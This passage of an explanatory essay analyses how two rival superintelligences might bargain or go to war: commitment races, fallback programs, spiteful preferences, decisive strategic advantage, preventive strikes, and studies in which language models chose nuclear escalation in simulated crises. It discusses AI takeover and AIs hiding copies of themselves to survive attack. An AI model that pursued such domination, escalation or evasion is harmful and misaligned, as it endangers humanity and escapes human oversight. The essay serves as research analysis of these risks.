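*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that superintelligences could escape the race if each AI did not simulate the other until it had committed. Within days the writer found a possibly fatal flaw and made a smaller claim, that if both AIs race and their demands overlap slightly, they could still keep the overlap from turning into a disaster. That would help with the 5% dispute above, but perhaps not if each AI demanded 60%.

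### Fallback rules for incompatible commitments

An AI could make its commitment conditional on its rival's. It might demand 60% but accept half if its rival also demanded 60%. Even then, the two could still fight, as DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which models agents as programs that can read each other's code.

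In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and neither employer gets anything. An assistant could run a program that insists on its own employer's favourite slot but gives way if the other program always insists on its own. If each assistant expects the other to run this program, each does best to run one that never gives way. Both programs then insist, and there is no meeting. The programs can read each other, but only after the assistants have chosen them.

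DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a fallback to each program. It behaves as before, but if this would lead to a clash and the other program has the same fallback, both choose slot 3. The employers then get 1 each instead of nothing. This is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves neither side worse off whatever the two had originally planned. In the demand game, the AIs could replace the war with a lottery that had the same odds. Each would then expect 0.5 instead of 0.3, if the loser could be held to the result.

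Under certain assumptions, each side always does at least as well by adding some such fallback. One assumption is that nobody treats a program more harshly because it has a fallback. This matters because an AI with less to fear from a clash may be tempted to demand more. Suppose a poor fallback gave each AI 0.35 after a clash instead of 0.3. An AI would now commit to 60% if it thought its rival less than two-thirds likely to do so. If each committed two-thirds of the time, they would clash four times in nine instead of one in four, and each would expect about 0.43, down from 0.45 without the fallback. The fallback is safe only if the AIs keep their original demands.

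The two sides also have to agree on a fallback, which could revive the dispute they were trying to avoid. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program specify a set of fallbacks it would accept, depending on what the other program accepts. Under similar assumptions, both sides then have reason to choose programs that guarantee each of them at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least.

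In the meeting example, this floor is 1 for each employer. In the demand game, if the only possible divisions are 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60, each AI has a floor of 0.4, which is better than war. But if the AIs could divide the stake in any proportion, giving everything to the rival would also be efficient, and the floor would be zero. For a prize as divisible as a universe full of galaxies, the floor may therefore be very low, although the AIs might still agree on a good fallback. The proofs also assume that the programs can read each other exactly, which two opaque AIs could not do.

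### Preferences that make war more attractive

So far, both AIs have wanted only to get as much of the stake as possible. Some goals would make war less bad for the AI that had them. Clifton calls these conflict-prone preferences, and they include spite, unforgivingness and a taste for risk.

A spiteful AI gains something from its rival's losses, which narrows the bargaining range. In the example from the basic model, the range for A's share ran from 0.6 to 0.8. If each AI values a loss to its rival half as much as an equal gain to itself, the range runs only from about 0.67 to 0.73, a third of its former width. If each values the other's loss as much as its own gain, the two are in pure conflict and both will accept only one division.

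If the AIs are risk-seeking, there can be no bargaining range. Suppose each AI values a share of the universe at the square of its size, so that half is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. A then needs about 77% to match the value of war and B needs about 45%, so no division can satisfy both. A lottery still could, because it would give each AI its gamble without the destruction.

An unforgiving AI would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything short of its preferred settlement. If two such AIs prefer different settlements, they act as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to make one. Clifton thinks an AI would almost always lose something by going to war. Milder versions of these preferences are more plausible, and they make every other cause of war more dangerous because they leave fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

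Training could produce such preferences by accident. If a training process rewards an AI for beating its opponents instead of for its own score, an AI with only one opponent gains by giving up one point to make that opponent lose two. Biologists have used similar reasoning to explain how spite might evolve. The effect should be weaker when there are many competitors, since harming one of them also helps the others. Clifton also cites a simple bargaining model in which a minority of unforgiving agents can survive in an evolving population, because being more rational has its own disadvantages.

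An AI could also learn spite from human behaviour. People often assume that whatever the other side gains must be their own loss, even when both could gain. An AI that learned its preferences from people's choices might mistake this error for spite and copy it. A superintelligence could probably correct a bad habit once it saw that the habit worked against its goals, but it would have no such reason to give up spite that was part of those goals.

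### AIs that are not single actors, and more than two AIs

Clifton's list covers agents that each have one set of goals. But copies of an AI that did different work could learn different things and develop different goals. The copies in charge of weapons might then decide when to fight based on their own goals, like the self-interested leaders in Jackson and Morelli's survey.

In the demand game, war is worth 0.3 to each AI, and B would never let A have more than 0.7. Suppose the copies that control A's weapons get a fifth of whatever A keeps in peace, but half of whatever A has after a war. War is worth 0.15 to them, so they will accept a settlement only if A gets at least 0.75, which is more than B would allow. They choose war, although A as a whole would have done much better with half the stake. The rest of A could promise them a larger share of the peace, but A would then have an internal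 commitment problem, because these copies would have to believe that the others would keep the promise once the danger was over. B would also be unsure whether an attack was A's policy or the work of a few copies.

With three rivals instead of two, the blocking coalitions that Jackson and Morelli describe would become possible. Suppose there are three equally strong AIs, any two of which could defeat the third. An equal split gives each a third. Two of them could instead attack the third and each take half of what survived the war. The third AI would then offer one of the attackers a better deal to change sides.

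When three AIs divide a stake, any two could join to attack the third. A division is safe from this only if every pair already has at least as much as it could get by attacking. If war destroys a fraction c of the stake, each pair needs at least 1 − c of it. The three pairs' shares add up to 2, because each AI's share is counted twice, so 3 × (1 − c) can be at most 2. A safe division therefore exists only if war would destroy at least a third of the stake.

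Clifton's argument doesn't rule this out, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one agent changing its strategy at a time. All three AIs could still bind themselves to an equal split, provided they did so before any two bound themselves to each other. The scenario has only two superintelligences, but a third could arrive a few weeks later.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't yet observe superintelligences bargaining, but several have put existing language models, AI systems that generate text, into simplified conflicts.

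In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 320 short games. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and an attack ended the game. From best to worst, an agent's outcomes were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Two agents who didn't know how long the game would last went to war in 65% of games, nearly always in the first period. With three agents, war broke out in 81.3% of games. When two agents knew the game would last exactly ten periods, they fought every time. When they could send each other non-binding messages, the rate fell to 42.5%.

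These results match what theory predicts, including the greater danger with three parties. But the models may have learned the theory from their training data, so the match is weak evidence for it. The agents also could not make binding promises, and the settlement view depends on that ability. Chupilkin presents the games mainly as a way to explore theories and warns against applying the results directly to states.

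In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

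At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents backed down after only 25% of the nuclear moves. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident turned a lesser strike or a final warning into total war. The models' behaviour also changed with the setting. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one, in part because its opponents had learned to expect restraint. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

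The models discussed credibility, reputation and closing windows of opportunity, but they never settled through a concession. This is weak evidence against the idea that skill in strategic reasoning is enough to bring peace. But every game ended with a winner, decided on points if necessary, so a player had much less to gain from compromise than the sides in Fearon's model. The accidents in the games may be more relevant to superintelligences, because an AI attacked by a few of its rival's copies would be just as unsure what the rival had intended.

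Other experiments suggest that such choices are weak evidence of stable preferences. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the wording and the country they advised, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

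Even the language of the question can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave nine models the same decision in a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. They report that some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English.

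Small changes by the user also have large effects. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had Mistral-7B, a small model, play eight countries over 14 simulated days and scored how aggressive the countries' actions were. Asking the model to think about ways to reduce tension lowered the average score by 57%, and making its output less random lowered it by 48%. They tested only this model, which they deliberately chose for its limited safety training, and ran each setting ten times.

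A superintelligence with settled goals would presumably not change its mind about nuclear war because someone rephrased the question. The models in these experiments also couldn't inspect each other's code, bind themselves to a treaty or build a joint successor. The experiments therefore can't test the first camp's main argument and provide only weak support for the second camp.

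## The view that the leader wins before there is a real contest

The first two camps disagree about whether rival superintelligences would reach a deal, but both assume that each AI could do the other serious harm. The third camp doubts this and doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because its members think a single AI could quite easily gain an advantage that would end any such fight quickly. Some people who expect fights agree that speed would matter a lot. An AI that develops a few days faster adds almost nothing to what the AIs together can get from the universe, but it might greatly increase its own share.

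In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination". This requires more than the ability to win a war, since an AI that could destroy its rival only by destroying itself would not have it. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay that questions the case for racing to build advanced AI, treats the possibility of such an advantage as a premise that needs its own defence. The premise needs more defence if the leader is only three weeks ahead.

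### When a short lead is enough

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn the view into a simple model. Each AI goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is pursuing its goals independently and can start preparing an attack or a defence. The leader then needs some time to prepare an attack that would disable the follower for good. The follower finishes its takeoff later and needs some time to prepare a defence. The leader wins if

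attack time < lead + defence time.

Suppose the leader is 21 days ahead, an attack takes 10 days to prepare and a defence takes 5. The leader can attack on day 10, but the follower's defence is not ready until day 26. If the attack took 40 days to prepare, the defence would be ready in time. Both AIs have the same takeoff length in the model, so that length doesn't affect the result, and a slow takeoff wouldn't protect the follower by itself.

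The follower has to match the leader's speed and also make up for its late start. The leader is sure to win if its attack takes less time than the follower's defence, however short the lead, or less time than the lead, however quick the defence. The follower could win by attacking only if the leader's defence took longer to prepare than the lead plus the follower's attack time.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, someone who expects a lead of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half as long as the attack time might conclude that the leader has at least a 92% chance of winning. In other examples, all three times are normally distributed. With an average lead of 60 days, an average attack time of 6 days and an average defence time of 3 days, the leader is almost certain to win. With an average lead of 15 days and an average attack time of 30 days, the leader's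 chance of winning is about 0.3%.

A lead of three weeks falls between these cases. If the uncertainty is the same as in the 0.3% example and defence still takes 3 days, the leader's chance is about 82% when an attack takes 20 days on average and about 8% when it takes 30. So whether the view is right depends on how fast a superintelligence could prepare a decisive attack. An attack on the follower's software might take days, but one that required new factories and weapons would probably take longer than the lead.

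Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attack to be faster than defence, based on research in cybersecurity. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding one the defender missed. The defender is safe only once it has found nearly all of them. The same research suggests that the balance may shift towards defence as both sides invest more. Two superintelligences would search very thoroughly, which should help the defender, although a follower that had only just become superintelligent might not have had time to finish searching.

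The basic model also assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can. Whether it would have good reason to is a question about preventive war.

### Turning a lead into a chance of winning

The model treats the outcome as certain, but greater strength usually only improves a side's chance of winning. Economists describe this with a contest function, which turns the two sides' relative strength into each side's probability of victory.

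If both AIs' capability doubles every d days and the leader is L days ahead, the leader is r = 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. Under a common contest function, the leader wins with probability r^m / (r^m + 1), where m measures how strongly relative capability decides the outcome. The table shows the leader's chance of winning with a three-week lead.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to the follower's | Chance of winning, m = 1 | Chance of winning, m = 3 |
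|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.13 | 53% | 59% |
| Month | 1.6 | 62% | 81% |
| Week | 8 | 89% | 99.8% |
| Day | About 2 million | Over 99.9999% | Practically certain |

These chances are only illustrative, because nobody has measured m for a conflict between AIs and capability is not really a single quantity that doubles. Still, the table makes the disagreement clearer. A three-week lead gives the leader only slightly better than even odds if capability doubles every four months, but it leaves the follower no realistic chance if capability doubles every day.

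According to *Leading AI companies*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month. But this measures how much the researchers use AI, and is only weak evidence of how fast AI itself is improving.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* on the military importance of superintelligence, claims that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. If capability doubles every four months, a one-year lead makes the leader eight times as capable, as does a three-week lead if capability doubles every week. Someone who accepts the essay's claim could therefore believe the same about a three-week lead if progress were about 17 times faster.

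The comparison has a weakness, because the coalition had years to turn its better technology into tanks and missiles. A superintelligence eight times as capable as its rival at research would not have eight times as many weapons after three weeks. Most of its advantage would have to come from software, persuasion or better use of existing weapons.

### How the lead changes over time

The table assumes that capability keeps doubling at a steady rate, so the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's never changes. With a weekly doubling time, the leader is eight times as capable as the follower in the first week and still eight times as capable in the tenth, so waiting makes no difference to the leader's chances.

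If each advance also speeds up the next, the leader pulls away, and a lead that hardly matters at first could become overwhelming within months. Suppose capability grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the number of weeks left until a date at which it would in theory become infinite. No real process could get that far, but the formula is a simple way to describe growth that accelerates until some limit stops it. A follower three weeks behind has w + 3 weeks left, so the leader is 1 + 3/w times as capable. That ratio is 1.1 when the leader has 30 weeks left, 2 when it has three weeks left and 8 when it has three days left.

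If capability approaches a ceiling, the follower catches up. On a logistic (S-shaped) curve that begins with weekly doubling, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is close to 8 at first and falls to 4.5 when the leader reaches half of the ceiling. It is about 1.8 three weeks later and 1.1 three weeks after that. With m = 1, the leader's chance of winning falls from 89% to 53%, so any decisive advantage would be temporary.

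Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning will stay the same or rise. This is true if the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two AIs' capabilities. If it depends on the ratio, linear growth helps the follower. An AI that has been growing for six weeks is twice as capable as one that has been growing for three, but when they have been growing for 30 and 27 weeks, it is only about 1.1 times as capable. Economists use both kinds of contest function, and it isn't clear which would suit a war between AIs.

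Bostrom gives an example of accelerating growth. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which it mostly improves itself and reaches strong superintelligence in three more months. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom concludes that it would have a decisive strategic advantage.

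If the lead were three weeks on the same timetable, the follower would be more than two months past the crossover when the leader reached strong superintelligence, and would reach that level three weeks later. The example works only if the fast stretch takes less than three weeks.

### How far apart AI developers are now

Nobody can measure the gap between two superintelligences, but there is evidence about the gaps between today's developers. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top for 352 days after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. Seventeen models took the lead after GPT-4 up to June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

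This makes a gap of weeks look realistic, but a developer can keep the lead when one of its models loses it. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model. OpenAI's models led the index without a break from April to November 2025, about seven months.

Some of the changes at the top are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three weeks of progress is worth about 0.8 points. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model from June 2026, scored 162.5, but its true score could plausibly be three points higher or lower, so the index could not reliably detect a three-week lead. The model was slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in an earlier version of the index and slightly ahead in a later one.

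Other measures also show the best developers close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that four companies' models were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on a rating based on people's votes. As in chess ratings, a 25-point gap means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model only about 54% of the time. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that the top three models on the firm's own index came from three different companies and were within three points of each other.

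The gaps behind the leaders are longer. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months.

All these figures compare released models, and a company may use a stronger model internally for some time before releasing it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more groups try to build advanced AI, and to grow if capability advances in unpredictable jumps. The figures therefore make a gap of a few weeks plausible, but they don't show that it would be decisive, and at the present rate of progress it clearly wouldn't be.

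### What could keep the follower in the contest

Critics expect something more like the Industrial Revolution than a single AI's sudden victory. They think progress will be continuous and spread among many groups, that technology will move between them through trade and theft, and that coalitions will form against whoever is ahead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes this view and then argues against it.

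One reason to doubt this view is that a leader with better methods would not necessarily have more chips, and chips take a long time to make. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, if the two companies started with equal spending, Anthropic would be spending less than 2% more than OpenAI after three weeks. The two AIs might even run in data centres that belong to the same cloud company, so the leader could lose some of its own chips by attacking the follower's. The leader could still gain a lot by using its chips more efficiently, but only until it ran out of improvements to make.

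The follower might also obtain the leader's methods. If it always got them a week late and could use them at once, it would be one week behind instead of three, and at a weekly doubling time the leader would be twice as capable as the follower instead of eight times as capable. Defenders of the third view reply that a leader can use everything its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. Critics answer that a group that doesn't share its technology earns less money and falls behind in computing power. That seems right over several years, but the leader might need to keep its secrets for only a few weeks.

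Coalitions could matter more. If capabilities simply added up, two followers working together would easily outmatch a leader that was 1.13 times as capable as each of them, but it would take eight to equal a leader that was eight times as capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the leader would also have to divide its resources among several attacks and would win outright only if every attack succeeded. With an independent 90% chance against each of five followers, it would have about a 59% chance of beating them all. The scenario has only one other superintelligence, but weaker AIs or governments might join it. But the countries ranked second to tenth could probably defeat the strongest country together, and they rarely try.

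Finally, the follower could hide copies of itself. The leader's attack counts as a success in the model only if it disables the follower permanently, so hidden copies make the attack take longer. If the follower has hidden 50 copies and the leader has a 95% chance of finding each one, the leader has only about an 8% chance of finding them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.9% chance of finding each one.

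A surviving copy might not be a serious rival. It would have little computing power, while the leader would control most of the world's and could watch for any attempt to get more. The copy might still be able to do some damage, which would give the follower something to bargain with.

### Surrender for a small share

Both sides have reason to bargain even when one is almost certain to lose, because, as Slantchev noted, the loser can still impose costs on the winner. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.998, as in the weekly row of the table with m = 3, and that the war would cost each side 1% of the stake. War is then worth 0.988 of the stake to the leader and less than nothing to the follower, so both would prefer a deal that gave the follower any share below 1.2%. The follower could therefore surrender control in return for a small part of the universe.

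Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that such a bargain would work. They argue that the follower has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards and the concessions would make the attack easier. They allow for exceptions if the AIs' designers gave them a basic drive to tell the truth and keep bargains, or if the leader stood to gain a lot from trading with the follower.

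Their argument is weaker when the follower has almost nothing to lose. Suppose the follower surrenders completely and gets nothing if the leader breaks its promise. If the follower would expect to gain something by fighting, it has to be fairly confident that the leader will keep its word. The table shows how confident it would need to be if each side again loses 1% in a war, even if the leader offers the most it would give up to avoid fighting.

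| Leader's chance of winning a war | Largest share the leader would offer | Value of war to the follower | Confidence the follower needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 48% | 46% | 96% |
| 90% | 11% | 9% | 82% |
| 99% | 2% | 0 | Any chance at all |

The commitment problem is most serious when the two AIs are evenly matched. If the leader's advantage is as large as the third camp believes, the follower should surrender even to a leader it hardly trusts, and there may be no war. An AI might still fight if it had already bound itself to resist, or if it cared more about punishing its rival than about its own share.

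The follower might not receive its share, because once it had surrendered, it could not punish the leader for breaking the promise. It might keep some hidden copies of itself as a guarantee, but then the leader would have a reason to hunt them down. A jointly built successor would solve the problem, though a leader that could win easily might not want to hand over control.

The leader might keep its promise because it would be giving up only about 1% of the universe. A weak preference for honesty might be enough, as might a wish to be believed by some future opponent. But nothing in the scenario implies that a misaligned AI would have either motive. If it cared only about filling the universe with something of its own, 1% would still be a lot to give away for nothing.

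## Does a fast-growing rival invite a preventive strike?

Although the leader in the third camp's model attacks as soon as it can, an AI that expects to be stronger next month has a reason to wait, and its rival then has a reason to attack soon. Whether either would strike depends on how their chances of winning change, and on how much the one whose chances are shrinking would value a later peace.

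### When the declining side does better to fight

Fearon and Powell both study this with models in which two sides bargain repeatedly over a stake that yields a little income at a time, such as a province. Suppose each round of bargaining covers a week and all the income, present and future, is worth 1. The weight of the future, δ, is the share of that total that comes after the current week. If δ is 0.999, this week's income is worth 0.001 and all later income is worth 0.999.

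The declining side would win a war today with probability p1, but only with the lower probability p2 from next week on. A war decides for good who gets the stake, and it costs the declining side c, so war today is worth p1 − c to it. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this week is all of this week's income, 1 − δ. After that it gets a share s of the stake under whatever deal the two reach next week, which is worth δs today. The declining side therefore fights if

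p1 − c > (1 − δ) + δs.

The rival might like to promise the declining side a large s, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. Next week the two will bargain again with the new odds, and s will fall somewhere between p2 − c and p2 plus the rival's own cost of war. Below that range the declining side would rather fight, and above it the rival would.

Suppose p1 is 0.5, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.05 and δ is 0.999. War today is then worth 0.45 to the declining side. The table compares this with the most it could get from peace.

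| Chance of winning from next week | Who takes the gains from peace | Later share, s | Most that peace is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Declining side | 0.15 | 0.151 | Strike |
| 0.45 | Declining side | 0.50 | 0.501 | Peace |
| 0.45 | Both equally | 0.45 | 0.451 | Peace, barely |
| 0.45 | Rival | 0.40 | 0.401 | Strike |

If the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.1, it strikes however the later bargaining might go. The rival would promise it half of the stake to prevent this, since keeping the other half is worth more to the rival than the 0.45 it could expect from a war today. But by next week a war would be worth 0.85 to the rival, so it would have no reason to hand over half. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack by its rival.

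When δ is close to 1, the declining side is sure to strike if its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined cost of war, which is 0.1 here. Powell shows that much the same condition, a shift in power larger than what the sides save by not fighting, explains several other kinds of conflict, including coups and long civil wars.

### Who takes the gains from peace

If the fall is smaller than that, the outcome depends on which side gets the benefit of avoiding a war. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands and gets all of it. The cost of war then hardly deters the declining side, which bears the cost directly if it fights now and loses the same amount if it waits, because its rival can cut its share by that much before it would rather fight than accept. With δ at 0.999, the cost has only a thousandth of its full weight in the decision, so almost any decline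 is enough to cause a war.

In Powell's version of the same model, the declining side makes the offers, so it keeps the gains from avoiding war and is much harder to provoke. If war would destroy a tenth of everything, the declining side fights only if its chance of winning will fall by more than about 11 percentage points. Neither version specifies who would make the offers when two superintelligences bargain, so the theory gives no definite answer when the decline is small.

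Binding threats would help the declining side a little. Fearon notes that this side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself today to fight next week instead of accepting worse terms, it would have a stronger bargaining position later and less need to strike now. In the example where its chance of winning falls to 0.45, an AI could bind itself to reject any later share below 0.49. Its rival would accept the remaining 0.51, since war would be worth only 0.50 to it. But if the AI's chance falls to 0.1, the same threat fails, because the rival would rather fight than give up more than 0.15. Both AIs might also bind themselves, which again risks incompatible commitments.

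### Why concessions this week are not enough

The rising side could try to avoid war by giving up everything it can now in return for being allowed to grow. This might work between states if the shift in power takes decades, since much of what they care about would come before the shift was complete. It works badly when nearly all the value lies in the future. With δ at 0.999, all of this week's income is worth a thousandth of the stake, while the declining side in the first example would need about 0.3 of the stake more to be as well off as if it fought.

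A slower decline would help avert a preventive strike only if it were very slow. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.1, and it keeps all the gains from peace. The rising side can always wait until the decline is over and then fight a war worth 0.85 to it, so any peaceful arrangement must give it at least the present value of that war. At a weekly δ of 0.999, a discount rate of about 5% a year, the decline would have to take more than eight years before payments along the way could compensate the declining side. At 1% a year, it would have to take about 43 years. An AI that wants to fill galaxies for billions of years might discount the future even less. Two AIs that are weeks apart therefore have almost no room to trade present income for future power.

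The rising side could also hand over lasting assets, such as data centres or factories. That would be a much larger concession, but it would also change who would win a war, so it is discussed with the remedies below.

### Which of the two AIs is declining

The danger of a preventive strike comes from unequal growth. If both AIs keep growing at the same steady rate, the odds stay the same and neither has a preventive motive, however fast they grow. If each advance speeds up the next, the leader pulls away and the follower is the declining side. Under the simplest version of the odds used earlier for a three-week lead, the follower's chance of winning falls from about 48% when the leader is 30 weeks from its theoretical limit to 11% when the leader is three days from it. Peace is then possible only if the two AIs would together lose at least 37% of the stake in a war. If capability levels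 off instead, the follower catches up and the leader is the declining side. The leader's chance of winning falls from 89% to 53%, and peace requires combined losses of at least 36%.

A leader that is being caught is more dangerous than a follower that is falling behind, because it has both the motive and the strength to strike. The follower has a motive but a poor chance of success. If its chance of winning is already only 5% when it becomes superintelligent, a war that costs it 0.05 has an expected value of zero. Its motive is strongest while it is still fairly close to the leader. The third camp's model requires a side in the leader's position, which gains by attacking as early as it can.

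The leader could also have a short window of advantage even if its research is speeding up. In the earlier example, the leader's attack was ready on day 10 and the follower's defence on day 26. Between those days the leader would almost certainly win, and afterwards it might not, so it is a declining side even though it is improving faster than its rival. A sudden jump in ability would have a similar effect. If a certain amount of computing power brings a new skill, and the leader gets there three weeks before the follower, the leader is unusually strong for those three weeks and knows that its advantage will end.

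A leader that expects its advantage to last and grow has the opposite incentive, to keep the peace. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will avoid war because peace lets them go on growing. They give Germany and Japan in the Second World War as important cases of rising states that went to war anyway. A rising AI might also strike first because it expects the declining power to attack, as Simon Goldstein notes of rising powers in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

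The AIs may not know which path they are on. If the leader expects the follower to catch up while the follower expects the leader to pull away, each thinks it is declining and has a reason to strike. If each instead expects to gain on the other, both will be content to wait. A bet like those Dai's merger allows, with terms that depend on whose forecast proves right, could settle the disagreement if both AIs could be held to it.

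### Prevention and preemption

An AI that could prove it had no intention of attacking would remove its rival's reason for a preemptive strike but not for a preventive one, because a declining rival objects to the terms of the later peace.

Powell shows that preemptive and preventive motives still have something in common. When striking first brings an advantage, a side that keeps talking gives the other the chance to strike first, so its own chance of winning falls as soon as it holds back. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. If war would destroy a tenth of the stake, bargaining breaks down once a side's chance of winning is more than about 11 percentage points higher if it attacks than if it is attacked. Unlike a preventive motive, this gunslingers' problem remains when the rival stops growing.

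Fearon distinguishes three kinds of advantage for the attacker, which affect the risk of war differently. If attacking improves the odds of winning, the range of safe deals shrinks and may vanish. If attacking only uses fewer resources than defending, the range narrows but no commitment problem arises. If the technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, both sides may become more cautious because they have more to lose. Cyberattacks between AIs could easily both improve the attacker's odds and make stalemate less likely, so quick and powerful weapons wouldn't obviously make war more likely overall.

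A defender's advantage, by contrast, greatly widens the range of safe divisions. In the earlier example, A won with probability 0.8 if it struck first and 0.6 if B did, war cost each side 0.1, and only one division was safe. If A instead won with probability 0.6 when it struck first and 0.8 when B did, every division that gave A between 0.5 and 0.9 would be safe.

Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, Fearon finds none who thought war was certain however the diplomatic dispute turned out. They had lived in peace with the same military technology until then. Two AIs a few weeks old would have no such experience to reassure them, and each would have to work out from theory how dangerous waiting was.

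### What a secure ability to retaliate changes

Suppose each AI could retaliate so heavily that a war would, on average, do each of them damage equal to 40% of the stake instead of 5%. If the declining side has a 50% chance of winning, war today is then worth only 10% of the stake to it. It will keep the peace if it expects to get about 10% later, where before it needed about 45%.

The ability to retaliate also protects the declining side's later share. If its chance of winning falls to 0.1 but its rival would still lose 0.4 in a war, the rival would give up as much as half the stake to avoid one. The declining side might not get that much, but it has a good chance of getting the 10% it needs. Much of the danger of a fast-growing rival therefore disappears if its growth doesn't let it escape retaliation.

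This condition is hard to meet. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that powerful AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear-armed states. They point out that AI would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many difficult technical conditions to hold. But a state might fear losing its deterrent even if it would never lose it. If a follower's hidden copies or weapons would soon be useless, the coming loss of its ability to retaliate would itself be the shift in power, and the follower could act only before that happened.

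The ability also has to survive an attack, because weapons that a rival could destroy in a first strike give that rival another reason to strike first.

### A promise not to grow

The simplest remedy is for the rising AI to promise not to use its new strength. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the political science blog Political Violence at a Glance, notes that both sides would welcome such a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising side was dominant.

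Patell and Guest look for ways to make such a promise credible when the United States expects to develop powerful AI before its adversaries do. They use *restraint* to mean a decision not to threaten the survival of other states even if AI made that easy. A government can send costly signals, such as public promises that would damage its reputation if it broke them. It can also give what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible to destroy its adversaries later.

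They identify two problems with signals, and both apply to AIs. First, a signal's cost has to matter after the shift in power as well as before. A sum that is enormous today may be trivial to a state that AI has made much richer, so an aggressive government might pay it, wait, and then attack. A ruined reputation also matters less to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and with only two superintelligences, there would be hardly anyone to punish a broken promise.

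The second problem is that whoever made the promise may change. Governments get new leaders, and even the same leader can have a change of mind, perhaps especially after becoming very powerful. An AI that is rewriting itself might end up with different goals, and it couldn't reassure its rival about this unless it knew how to keep its goals fixed. If it did know, it would have an advantage over any government, since it could build the promise into its successors.

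Foreclosure guarantees look more promising between AIs because they don't depend on what the rising side will want later. But Patell and Guest think that in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that one side will gain overwhelming new capabilities, credible restraint would take both great political effort and technical breakthroughs. Two AIs would have to find an equivalent within weeks.

### Sharing or limiting the new strength

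The rising side can also give away part of what makes it stronger. Fearon points out that it may want to do this to avoid being attacked. He cites a similar custom among European states, which expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains. This reduced the incentive for a preventive war.

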